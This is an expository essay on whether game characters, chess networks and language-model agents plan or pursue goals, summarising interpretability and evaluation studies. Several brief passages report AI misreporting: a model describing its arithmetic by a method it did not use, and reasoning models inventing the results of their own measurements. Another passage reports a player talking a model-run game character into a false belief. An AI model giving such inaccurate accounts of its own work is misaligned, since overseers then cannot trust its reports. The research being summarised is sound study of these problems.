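Nobody could build Block's machine, because it would have to store more series of sentences than there are particles in the universe. Block took an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words and assumed that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible series.

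Block replied that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. He also suggested that the programmers could save space by restricting the conversation to 850 words of Basic English, or by having the machine imitate someone too bored to pay attention. They could also replace the list with a branching tree, which stores each shared opening once and needs only one reply to each remark. But if the judge types fifty of the 100 sentences, the tree still has about 10⁷⁵⁰ branches. Block accepted that these methods only delay the point at which longer conversations require too much storage.

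His reply succeeds as an argument against a definition of intelligence, but the objection is still useful to a tester. If a real system replies sensibly through an hour of unrestricted conversation, it cannot be looking up whole conversations, because no computer could store them all. Its method may still be unimpressive. Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist, a program of about 200 lines, picked its replies by looking for key words such as "father", yet his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

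Tables also grow quickly in games. If each of the 17 symbols in the *F.E.A.R.* planner could only be yes or no, there would be 2¹⁷ = 131,072 possible situations. A developer who wrote one answer a minute for eight hours a day would need 273 days to fill the table for a single goal. The game's developers instead wrote 36 actions and used the planner to combine them.

An eighteenth symbol would double the table to 262,144 entries, while the planner might need only one or two new actions. Writing the table for 30 symbols would take the developer about 6,100 years.

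Many of those situations would never occur in play, and an author can cover thousands of them with one rule, such as "if the door is closed, push it". This saves space, but the script then treats a door that someone is holding shut like any other closed door.

### Who worked out the answer, and when

Block compared his machine with a two-way radio. Both give sensible replies that people, not the device, thought of. But the person at the other end of the radio hears each question before answering it, whereas the programmers wrote the machine's replies before the judge asked anything.

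He also imagined a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once. Jones waits for one to move, makes the same move against the other, and then plays the second grandmaster's reply against the first. Jones makes excellent moves in both games without working out any of them himself.

A stored answer can also be the system's own earlier work. Jacopin raised the idea of storing a game's recurring plans, which would let a guard look up a plan that its own search had once produced. The player on her fiftieth run does much the same when she follows a route she worked out on an earlier run.

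| System | Who worked out the answer | When | Can it answer a question nobody stored? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block's machine | Its programmers | Before the conversation | No |
| Two-way radio | The person at the other end | During the conversation | Only by passing it on to her |
| Planning guard | Its search program | During the chase | Yes, within its symbols and actions |
| Guard with stored plans and no search | An earlier run of the search program | Before the chase | No |
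| Player on her fiftieth run | The player | On an earlier run | Yes, by thinking again |

A tester can use the last column by looking for a question missing from the table. Block's machine has no such gap until the hour ends, but any table small enough to build would have gaps much sooner. Block didn't think the time limit answered his objection to Turing's test, since people die and couldn't pass a five-hundred-year test either.

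### Does pursuing goals require a world model?

A system that can reach new goals in new ways seems to need some knowledge of what its actions do. In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby proved that, under strong assumptions, a controller that makes its surroundings as predictable as possible must follow a fixed rule that assigns an action to each situation. They interpreted this rule as a model, and their theorem is often summarized as the stronger claim that anything able to control a system must be a model of it. But the rule could assign the same action to every situation, so by their standard a guard that always pushes would contain a model of the building.

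Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a result about prediction. By a world model they mean an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the effects of actions never change, though they may involve chance.
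- The agent can observe the whole state, and its own choices are not random.
- Someone can give it goals, including sequences of up to *n* sub-goals and choices between one sequence and another.
- For every such goal, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, this one must succeed at least 72% of the time.

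Under these conditions, anyone who can see what the agent does for each goal can work out the probabilities in its environment without inspecting the agent's internals. Suppose a kick opens a certain door 30% of the time, and the door then swings shut. A tester who doesn't know this figure has the agent kick the door 100 times and lets it choose whether to aim for at most *r* openings or for more than *r*.

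A good agent aims for more than *r* when *r* is 10, and for at most *r* when *r* is 60. The tester raises *r* one step at a time and finds that a perfect agent switches at 30, where "at most *r*" becomes the better bet. He concludes that the door opens on about 30% of kicks. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, so the tester gets a less exact figure.

If P is the true probability and P̂ is the recovered estimate, the error is at most:

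|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For the door, the formula gives these limits:

| Longest sequence of sub-goals (*n*) | Largest error if δ = 0 | Largest error if δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.092 | 0.130 |
| 501 | 0.029 | 0.041 |
| 5,001 | 0.009 | 0.013 |

An agent that often fails can therefore still contain an accurate model if it handles long enough sequences. The guarantee is weak for rare events, because an error of 0.009 is small relative to a probability of 0.3 but is nine times a probability of 0.001.

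The theorem does not apply to agents that look only one step ahead. Suppose an agent's only task is to get a door open with its next action. It has to rank kicking above pushing, but it would make the same choice whether their chances of success were 30% and 10% or 90% and 80%. Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect agent of this kind need not reveal anything about the individual probabilities.

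They also tried the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption about success. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and it improved as the agents learned to handle longer sequences.

The proof shows that the agent's policy contains the information in a world model, but not that the agent uses this information to plan. It makes no assumption about how the agent produces its choices. It would also apply to an enormous table listing the right action for every goal, although whoever built the table would have done all the predicting. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the meaning of "world model" remains ambiguous and that even a policy can be viewed as containing one. The theorem establishes a world model only in this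 broad sense, which doesn't require an internal representation that the system consults.

Richens and colleagues left open whether their claim holds when an agent cannot observe everything, like a guard who cannot see through a wall. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to such cases.

### Chess without a search

It is hard to say whether a trained network stores its answers or computes them, because nobody wrote the answers or the method that produces them. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tried to replace search with a network in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They took positions from 10 million online chess games and had Stockfish, a leading chess program that searches ahead, estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, which produced about 15 billion estimates. They trained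 a network to reproduce these estimates, then had it play by scoring every legal move and choosing the one with the highest score.

The largest network played fast games on the website Lichess and reached a rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level on that site. Its rating against other programs was 2299. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, each of which required a sequence of correct moves.

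Memory cannot explain the network's performance, because chess has far too many positions to store. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in the training data. Stockfish used search to compute the answers used in training, but the network had to produce its own answers for nearly all the puzzles.

The network sometimes draws games it was winning easily. Stockfish's estimates put a forced win in three moves and a forced win in five in the same top category, so the network may start on one win and then switch to another. The researchers had to consult Stockfish in such positions to keep the play consistent. A player following a plan would have less trouble finishing the game.

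This weakness suggests that the network does not carry a plan from one move to the next. It could still look ahead while calculating the score of a single move. Ruoss and colleagues did not intervene inside the network, so we can't tell from their results whether it does.

### Finding a future move inside a network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) intervened on the network that proposes moves for Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, after switching off the search that normally accompanies it. The network keeps a separate set of internal numbers for each square of the board, so researchers can alter what it has computed about one square.

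In one chess puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. A network could choose the knight move because it resembles good moves from its training. If the network looks ahead, its calculations about h4 should already affect its choice of the knight move.

The researchers made a second version of each position with a small change that affected which move was best. They ran the network on the original position but replaced its numbers for one square with those from the changed version, a technique called activation patching. Replacing the numbers for the square of the later move, h4 in this example, reduced the chance of the correct first move by the equivalent of a fall from 50% to 13%. Replacing the numbers for the most influential unrelated square had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%.

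They also found a link in the network that often carries information from the square of the later move to the square of the first one. They removed this link by setting one number to zero, out of about 1.5 million of its kind. In more than 10% of puzzles, this cut the chance of the correct move from, for example, 50% to 18% or less.

Finally, they trained a probe, a small program that reads a fact from a network's internal numbers. It identified the player's move after next with 92% accuracy. Its accuracy was only 15% on an untrained copy of the network, so the probe was not solving the puzzles itself.

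Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not, because these were likely to require looking ahead. They did not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, and they did not test whether it compares several lines of play. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found evidence that Leela considers several lines and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How far it looks depends strongly on the position.

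A network that looks ahead does not always act on the result. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated these tests on puzzles that Leela "forgets". It argues that the network's learned expectations about good moves can override its look-ahead. Someone who saw only the wrong move could easily conclude that the network had not looked ahead.

### Changing a plan in Sokoban

When Jenner and colleagues changed information about a future move, Leela's present choice got worse. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues went further by giving a program a different plan, which it then carried out.

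Their program plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a character pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid. The character cannot pull, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The program learned by reinforcement, and its designers gave it no world model or search algorithm. Bush and colleagues would call its behaviour planning only if the program formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence its actions.

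They trained probes to read, for each square, the direction from which the character would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it, if it would do either. Together, the readings for all the squares formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some examples, the program began with a short route that would not work and replaced it with a longer one.

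For the intervention, the researchers built puzzles with a short route and a long one. The program normally takes the short route. They changed its internal numbers to mark the short route as one it would never use and the start of the long route as its next direction. They counted a success only if the program then solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the changes with random numbers of similar size.

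| Change | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the character walk the long way | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Same, with random numbers | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Make it push a box the long way | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Same, with random numbers | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

When the researchers made the program stand still for five steps at the start, the plan they read from it matched its later actions more closely. During training, this extra time began to help it solve more puzzles at about the stage when the probes could reliably read its plans.

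The evidence that the program evaluates its plans is weaker, because it rests mainly on examples in which the program replaced a bad plan with a better one. The researchers also designed the puzzles for the intervention by hand. They found signs of planning in another type of network and in a small version of *Pac-Man*, but they left open whether an ordinary learning program would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

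### Rhymes chosen before the line begins

A language model produces text one piece at a time, but it can still plan ahead. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, examined how one of them completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". The model's second line ended with "a starving rabbit". The researchers expected it to write word by word, without much forethought until it needed a rhyme, but they found evidence that it had selected "rabbit" as a possible ending before it began the line.

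They found instead that features for "rabbit" were already active at the end of the first line. A feature here is a pattern of activity that researchers can associate with a particular idea or word. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". They also inserted a new target word in a sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time, often rewriting the whole line to fit it. For example, a line about a peaceful night became one about a meadow when the target was "green".

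This work covered one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and a small sample of poems. Two papers from 2026 tested other models. *Where's the Plan?*, by Ma and Rui, examined three families, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, in more than ten sizes. In all three, a probe at the end of the first line could detect the coming rhyme, and more easily in larger models. But when Ma and Rui replaced this information, only Gemma-3-27B, the largest model they name, depended on it. The other models contained the information but apparently did not use it from that point to write the next line.

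*What's the Plan?* reports that researchers can change the rhyme, or the answer to a question, by steering the internal activity of many models. This may be compatible with Ma and Rui's finding. Steering shows that a model will respond to an added signal about a later word, while Ma and Rui tested whether the model normally relies on the signal it already has.

A single answer can also combine storage and computation. When the Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, they found two parallel calculations. One estimated the size of the total, while the other used the memorised fact that 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the school method of adding the units and carrying the 1.

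The model also used the memorised fact in text that contained no sum. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it had to predict the year of publication. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the stored fact about 6 and 9 with the one about 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998.

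## Characters and agents run by language models

A developer who uses a language model to control a game character does not write the character's responses one by one, so she cannot look up in the code what it will do when someone holds a door shut. She still writes other parts of the system, such as the character's description and the program that calls the model. Before applying the earlier tests, a tester has to find out which part of the system picks the action.

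### A town of 25 characters

In *Generative Agents* (2023), Park, Morris and colleagues built a small simulated town inspired by *The Sims* and used a version of ChatGPT to run its 25 inhabitants. Each character began with a paragraph of description. John Lin, for instance, keeps the pharmacy, loves his family and likes to discuss local politics with his colleague Tom.

A language model responds only to the text it receives. "Generative Agents: Interactive Simulacra of Human Behavior" gives an example. When the researchers prompted a language model with a description of a student called Klaus and asked what he should do at noon, the answer was to eat lunch, and it was the same at 12:30 and at 1. They therefore added memory, reflection and planning.

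The program records whatever a character perceives as a dated sentence, such as "The refrigerator is empty". The model cannot read thousands of these at once, so the program scores each one for its bearing on the current situation:

score = recency + importance + relevance

The program scores each memory on recency, importance and relevance. Recency falls by 0.5% for every game hour since the program last retrieved the memory, which leaves 89% of it after a day (0.995²⁴). The language model rates importance from 1 to 10 when the program stores the memory. Cleaning a room got 2, and asking a crush out on a date got 8. Relevance measures how close the memory's meaning is to the current situation. The program rescales each score to run from 0 to 1, adds the three, and passes the memories with the highest totals to the model.

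The program made each character reflect two or three times a day, whenever the importance scores of recent events added up to more than 150. It gave the model the character's latest 100 memories, asked what questions could be answered from them, and stored the model's conclusions as new memories. Without reflection, Klaus said he would most like to spend an hour with a neighbour he often passed in his dormitory, but with it he chose Maria, who shared his interest in research.

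The model planned the character's day by writing an outline, then dividing it into hours and finally into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. As the game ran, the program repeatedly prompted the model to choose whether the character should continue with the plan or react to something new. When a user typed that Isabella's stove was burning, Isabella turned it off and made breakfast again, although nobody had written a rule about burning stoves.

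Ordinary code still fixed the order in which the program stored memories, retrieved them and consulted the model. Once the model had named a destination, a conventional route search took the character there. If someone blocked a path in this town, the detour would come from the route search, as it did for the soldier in *F.E.A.R.*

### The party at the café

The researchers gave Isabella the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party at the café where she worked, and gave Maria a crush on Klaus. They scripted nothing else about the party. Over two game days, Isabella invited people she met and decorated the café with Maria's help, and Maria asked Klaus to come with her. By the end, 13 of the 25 characters, including Isabella, knew about the party. The researchers checked the characters' memories to confirm that each had really heard about it.

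Five of the 12 invited characters came. Of the seven who stayed away, three mentioned other commitments, including a painter who was preparing a show. The other four said they were interested but had not planned to go. The program used separate requests to get a character's plan for the day and its answers to questions from the model, so the plan and the answers could be inconsistent.

To find out what each component contributed, Park and colleagues interviewed the characters with parts of the system switched off. One hundred people ranked the answers by how believable they were, and the researchers converted the rankings into ratings similar to those in chess:

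| Who answered | Rating |
|---|---|
| Full system | 29.89 |
| No reflection | 26.88 |
| No reflection or planning | 25.64 |
| People playing the character | 22.95 |
| No memory, reflection or planning | 21.21 |

The people were online workers who had watched a replay of the character's life, and the researchers did not present them as the best humans could do. The judges ranked only what the characters said. One question was what a character would do if breakfast were burning, and a believable answer does not show that the character would go to the stove. Park and colleagues compared the characters to animated Disney figures and denied that the characters had genuine agency.

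### What studios let the model decide

Characters in the most expensive games still speak lines that people wrote. *Grand Theft Auto VI*, released in November 2026, fills its streets and bars with passers-by who comment on what the player does. According to *How non-player characters in 'Grand Theft Auto VI' help create its big world* (Acovino, 2026), the studio had a team of writers for these remarks, which the industry calls barks. The publisher Ubisoft has discussed using a tool called Ghostwriter to produce first drafts of barks. A program would then do some of the writing, but the barks would still be scripted, because they would be stored before anyone starts to play.

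Other developers let a model produce the lines during play, as in the martial-arts role-playing game *Where Winds Meet*. PC Gamer's *Judging by the GPT-4o situation, game developers will have a big problem* quotes a player who convinced one of the game's characters that he had fathered a child, demanded child support and then told him the child had died. A writer is unlikely to have prepared for that conversation. A scripted character would have had no suitable reply, but it also could not have acquired the false belief. The anecdote does not show whether the character would have acted on the belief, for example by paying.

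In *Dead Meat*, a murder mystery, players can ask suspects anything they like. PC Gamer's *Company that makes generative AI-powered NPCs reports that 95% of players enjoy* describes a study that the game's developer ran with the University of Bristol. Sixty-eight people played for 20 minutes each, and 75% felt they could express themselves or make meaningful choices. This result concerns the players' choices, and the suspects may have chosen only what to say.

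Prototypes give the model more control over what characters do. In Ubisoft's *Teammates*, a player can tell a soldier to take cover behind a car and wait for an order to shoot. Computer Weekly's *In video games of the future, your AI teammates will actually listen* (2026) says the program interprets the sentence, checks the surroundings and carries out the manoeuvre. The order comes before the action here, unlike the soldiers' shouts in *F.E.A.R.* Speed is a problem, however. Ubisoft's early characters took more than three seconds to respond, a long time in a firefight.

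The company Atelico has demonstrated a shopkeeper who remembers that a player offered more for a sword the day before, and raises his price. Creative Bloq's *New AI game engine wants NPCs to remember what you did* points out that games have remembered players' decisions for decades, and that a memory which changes only a line of dialogue would not be much of an advance. The shopkeeper's memory also changes his price, but a developer could script that response in a few lines. To tell the difference, a tester would need to try offers and excuses that nobody had prepared for.

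### An agent that plays from the screen

An agent can also control a character from outside the game, as a human player does. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes one such agent, adapted from a small version of Gemini, Google's language model. The agent receives the picture on the screen and an instruction such as "Go to the campfire". It produces text that another program converts into key presses and mouse movements. Unlike the planner in *F.E.A.R.*, the agent has no access to the game's internal data.

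The team trained the agent on recordings of people playing, then used reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program could check. In the games used for training, it succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor and came close to human players. It remained weak at combat tasks such as hunting a deer in *Valheim*, which requires a player to creep up from downwind and react in a split second if the deer runs.

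Games left out of the training better test whether the agent depends on familiar situations. In *Minecraft*, it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, while its predecessor managed two. Gemini's training data probably included a lot about *Minecraft*, so the team also used *ASKA*, a recent Viking survival game, where the agent again beat its predecessor, by more than ten percentage points. People who had never played these games succeeded on about 19% of their first attempts at a sample of *Minecraft* tasks and 32% in *ASKA*. The team warned against comparing people and the agent too closely, because people more often ran out of time and the agent more often explored badly.

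A person usually sets the agent's goal by typing an instruction, but a model can also set it. In one experiment, Gemini generated tasks for the agent in *ASKA* and scored its attempts from 0 to 100. The agent then trained on these scored attempts. People still wrote the prompt specifying the kind of tasks to generate, and adjusted the scoring to match human preferences.

### The character's goal, the prompt's or the model's

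A tester can find the planning guard's goal in its code. When a language model runs a character, the goal that explains an action could come from at least three places: the description of the character, the prompt's instructions to the model, or the model's training.

Isabella's description gave her the plan to hold a party, but her agreeable manner seems to have come from the model's training. Park and colleagues found their characters unusually polite and cooperative, and they suspected the cause was instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. Other characters suggested that Isabella add a Shakespeare reading or a networking event to her party. These ideas did not suit the person in her description, but she rarely refused one, and she later said she was very interested in literature.

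A tester could separate these influences by changing one at a time. If the same model is still obliging when it plays a rude hermit, the description is probably not the cause. If a different model plays Isabella and turns down the Shakespeare reading, the first model's training is the more likely explanation.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, found a similar conflict in a much simpler setting. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a model from OpenAI, a text map of a small maze and had it move to a goal square one step at a time. In one version, the model had to fetch a key to get through a locked door, and it reached the goal in every run.

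The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which now had no use. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. In another maze with two equally short routes, the model picked up a useless key on one of them 67% of the time. The researchers suggested that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competed with the goal in the prompt.

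This resembles what psychologists call a habit, because seeing a key seems to prompt an action with a worthless result. Alternatively, the model may have a second, weaker goal of collecting keys. The researchers could test this by placing the key further and further out of the way to see how far the model would detour to get it.

### Ability and the use of ability

An agent that does badly at a task may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these explanations. They defined goal-directedness (GD) as the extent to which a model uses its abilities for the goal it has been given:

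GD = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result)

A model that makes full use of its abilities scores 1, and one that acts at random scores 0. Suppose the task is to build a tall tower. Random choices produce towers that average 15 cm, the model should be able to average 18 cm, and its actual towers average 17 cm. Its score is then (17 − 15) / (18 − 15) = 0.67. A less capable model that could average only 16 cm would score 1 if it reached that height.

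The difficulty is to find out what a model could do at full ability. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of three to five blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the readings were noisy. For a block of 8 cm, a single reading is typically off by about 0.8 cm, and the average of nine readings by about 0.27 cm. The researchers estimated full ability like this:

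1. As a separate task, ask the model to find the height of one block, and record its errors.
2. Simulate a builder that makes errors of this size about every block and stacks the two it believes are tallest.
3. Repeat the simulation 10,000 times and take the average height of the towers.

They used the same approach for all four tasks:

| Task | What the model had to do |
|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest tower of two |
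| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible |
| Plan and execute | Also build the two towers, although a fifth of its actions might go wrong and passages from Wikipedia interrupted it |
| Combined | Do all this without knowing the heights beforehand |

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2025. Several used their abilities fully on the cognitive-effort task, but none clearly did so on the two tasks that involved measuring. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, with shortfalls small enough to be due to chance. Every model took fewer readings of each block when measuring was part of a larger task. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified tower but did no better than the others when they also had to plan it, which lowered their scores.

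Models often get worse as a conversation grows longer, which could have produced the same pattern. To check this, the researchers led the Gemini models through the steps one at a time in a single long conversation. The models usually did better this way than when they managed the whole task themselves, so length could not fully explain the pattern. Gemini 2.0 Flash did a little better when prompted to "really go for it" and worse when told that the answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it fell well short of its estimated ability.

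The score measures only how well a model pursues the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short, and it would then lose points for measuring too little even if it pursued brevity very consistently. The models ranked similarly across the tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model, but a low score could come from either weak pursuit of the given goal or strong pursuit of another.

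The researchers also left out models that reason at length before answering, because these often made up the results of their own measurements. Arghal and colleagues later tested one such model, GPT-OSS-20B. They measured the share of its moves that were optimal, so their figures are not on the same scale as the earlier scores. The share was 97.3% on the smallest mazes and 78.7% on the largest.

### Stating a plan and following it

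In one run of the combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take several measurements, but then wrote "However, for now, I'll proceed" and built a poor tower. Similarly, the four characters who said they were interested in Isabella's party made no plan to attend. A language model learns to produce text that fits what came before, so it can start a task by writing a sensible plan even if its later actions don't depend on that plan.

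Being able to talk about a game doesn't make a language model able to play it. Before any training on gameplay, a small Gemini model succeeded at only 3.2% of the SIMA Team's tasks, and a larger one at 7.0%.

SIMA 2 produces written reasoning as it plays. When a user told it to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", it wrote that this meant the red house and went there. It learned to produce such text from recordings of successful human play to which Gemini Pro had added reasons the players had not stated. These examples taught the agent to produce reasoning that fits its actions. The sentence about the red house may have guided the agent's walk, or the same internal computation may have produced both the sentence and the walk.

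To test whether an agent's written plan steers its actions, a tester could replace "red house" with "blue house" in the agent's reasoning and let it continue. If the agent goes to the blue house, it does. If the agent still goes to the red one, the plan didn't steer its actions, at least in this case. The tester should also make edits that ought not to matter, such as replacing "house" with "building", to check whether any change at all alters where the agent goes.

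The written plan may also differ from one the model has formed internally. Arghal and colleagues trained probes to predict GPT-OSS-20B's upcoming moves from its internal activity. The probes identified the first move 41.5% of the time before the model had written any reasoning and 66.5% of the time afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. Before the reasoning, they also got the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The model's internal activity therefore contained some information about its route before it wrote any reasoning.

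Other probes recovered a blurred map of the maze. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on this map, so many of the model's mistakes may have come from representing the maze inaccurately rather than from failing to pursue the goal.

These readings do not show that the model uses the information. When researchers changed the Sokoban program's internal plan, the character took the other route. But when Arghal and colleagues changed GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity in one layer, at points like those the probes had read, its moves stayed the same. They could influence its moves only by changing all the layers at once, either where the model read the maze or just before it gave its answer.

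### The four changes again

An agent is more likely to meet an unexpected obstacle in a longer task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates agents by the length of the software tasks they can handle. An agent's 50% time horizon is the time a human expert needs for tasks that the agent is predicted to have a 50% chance of completing.

The table applies the four changes from the chase at the office to three kinds of system. In a dialogue character, a language model writes the speech and the game's code moves the body. In a fixed workflow, ordinary code sets the order of the steps and a model fills them in. In an open-ended agent, the model picks each step.

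"Observed" means the result comes from an experiment, "partly observed" means it comes from a similar but weaker change, and "predicted" means it is inferred from how the system works. The result about effort comes from Everitt and colleagues. The other results come from Arghal and colleagues, who changed the maze only between runs.

| Change | Dialogue character | Fixed workflow | Open-ended agent |
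|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the door | Predicted: talks sensibly about the door, while its body keeps pushing if the code says so | Predicted: stops or repeats the step, unless the code has a branch for stuck doors | Observed: fetched a key and opened a locked door in every run |
| Move the fugitive | Predicted: can say where she went if the game tells the model; its body follows only if the code tracks her | Predicted: goes to the old place, unless a step looks up the new one | Partly observed: did as well when the start and the goal changed places |
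| Call off the alarm | Predicted: agrees that the chase is over, while its body may carry on | Predicted: completes the remaining steps, unless one of them checks the alarm | Partly observed: did worse work when told that its answer didn't matter; nobody tested whether it would stop |
| Put the door on a timer | Predicted: can explain the timer, while its body keeps pushing | Predicted: pushes when it reaches that step | Partly observed: ignored a useless key in 83% of runs and picked it up in 17% |

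## Where engineers and lawmakers separate agents from automation

A workflow and an open-ended agent can run on the same language model, and companies sell both as "agents". In a post called *Building effective agents*, the software developer Simon Willison complained that most people who use the word seem to assume everyone else shares their definition. Some engineers have written down their definitions, and lawmakers have had to decide which products their rules cover. These definitions depend on different features, so a product can be an agent under one and automation under another.

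### Who picks the next step

Willison was praising Anthropic's December 2024 post of the same name, *Building effective agents*, by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang. The post defines a workflow as a system in which code written in advance determines how the model and its tools are used, and an agent as one in which the model directs its own process and picks its own tools.

Suppose a shop wants a program to handle refund requests. As a workflow, it could run like this:

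1. A language model sorts the customer's message into one of three types: late, damaged or unwanted.
2. Ordinary code looks up the order.
3. The code pays the refund if the order is less than 30 days old and cost under €100. Otherwise it passes the case to an employee.
4. The model writes a reply to the customer.

When the model runs as an agent, it receives the message and a list of tools for tasks such as looking up an order, writing to a customer and paying a refund. The model selects a tool, the code runs it and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the model finishes or reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

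If a customer writes that her parcel contained someone else's shoes, none of the three types fits, and the workflow may well classify her message as "damaged" and refund her. The agent could find the other customer's order and arrange an exchange, but it could also refund both customers by mistake.

Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks and agents for problems where nobody can predict the number of steps. Agents cost more, and their errors can compound. If each step has a 95% chance of succeeding and no later step repairs a mistake, a 20-step task succeeds about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

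This distinction is about control over the order of steps, and it doesn't require the model to predict or compare the results of its actions. A model that picked every tool by imitating its training data would still be an agent in this sense, though not a could/would/should algorithm. The planning guard in *F.E.A.R.* compares plans, but it contains no language model, so neither category was meant for it.

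### Three meanings of autonomy

Many definitions rely on the word "autonomy", which can mean just that a system runs without a person controlling it. The scripted guard is autonomous in this sense, because nobody controls it during play.

*Agentic Business Process Management* (Calvanese, Casciani et al., 2026) distinguishes automation, which carries out predefined tasks exactly as specified, from autonomy, in which a system perceives, reasons and chooses how to act within limits. By this definition, the scripted guard is automation. But the paper also describes "software agents", which run program code without deliberating, and the guard could also be one of these.

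The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig measure autonomy by how far an agent relies on its own percepts instead of its designer's knowledge. Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, reviewed 21 papers and found that many authors build on this account. It makes autonomy a matter of degree:

- The scripted guard perceives the closed door, but its author decided in advance what to do about it.
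- The planning guard is a little more autonomous, because it records that a particular door is impassable and stops relying on the assumption that doors open. It still takes the effects of kicking from its developer's list, however many kicks fail.
- The chess program perceives the position but judges it by its programmer's rules.
- The refund workflow reads each message, but its programmer settled what follows from each type.
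- The refund agent can check what a tool does by using it and reading the result.

The agent's starting knowledge is hard to place on this scale. It came from training on other people's text, so nobody typed it in and the agent did not perceive it. An agent that assumes a payment tool works like those described in that text is relying on prior knowledge, much as the planning guard does.

### Courses of action made during the run

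Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, defines agency as persistent, goal-directed computation that generates its courses of action as it runs, with limited resources and in an environment that is not fully specified. He writes that "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". His agent has four parts: a goal, a memory, an interface to its environment, and a policy generator that determines what to do.

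Foster arranges systems on a scale that runs from a fixed procedure to a policy with adjustable settings, then a planner, and finally an open-ended policy generator. Each step leaves more for the system to decide while it runs. He reserves the word "agent" for the far end, so a robot following a preset path does not qualify. A language model on its own does not qualify either, because it has no memory and pursues no goal from one exchange to the next.

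He anticipated the objection that planners have generated courses of action for decades. One was already making plans aboard a spacecraft a quarter of a century ago. He answered that engineers had to give a classical planner a complete model, with every action and its effects, for it to search. Today's agents also have to work out what the model should contain, such as what an unfamiliar tool will do or whether an action can be undone. The planning guard narrowly fails to count as an agent by this standard, because its developers supplied its whole model.

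Foster also argues that when a system makes its policy as it runs, nobody can inspect that policy beforehand. A trained model is a fixed function while it runs, as he acknowledges, so its responses are in a sense as settled as the guard's. In practice, though, nobody has listed the model's responses, and customers might write too many different messages for anyone to do so.

A company may care more about what an agent can affect than about how it plans. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) reports a global bank's working definition of an agent, which has two main requirements. The system must formulate and execute a sequence of actions by itself, and those actions must invoke other systems and change their state. The second requirement excludes an assistant that only answers questions. The bank was concerned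 about an agent's mistakes spreading into the bank's records and later decisions. Most of the deployments that Ali and colleagues saw were workflows with a few agentic steps.

### The AI Act and the chess program

The European Union's AI Act applies to AI systems, which Article 3(1) defines as machine-based systems designed to operate with some degree of autonomy. Such a system may adapt after deployment. For explicit or implicit objectives, it "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", such as predictions, content, recommendations and decisions, that can influence its surroundings.

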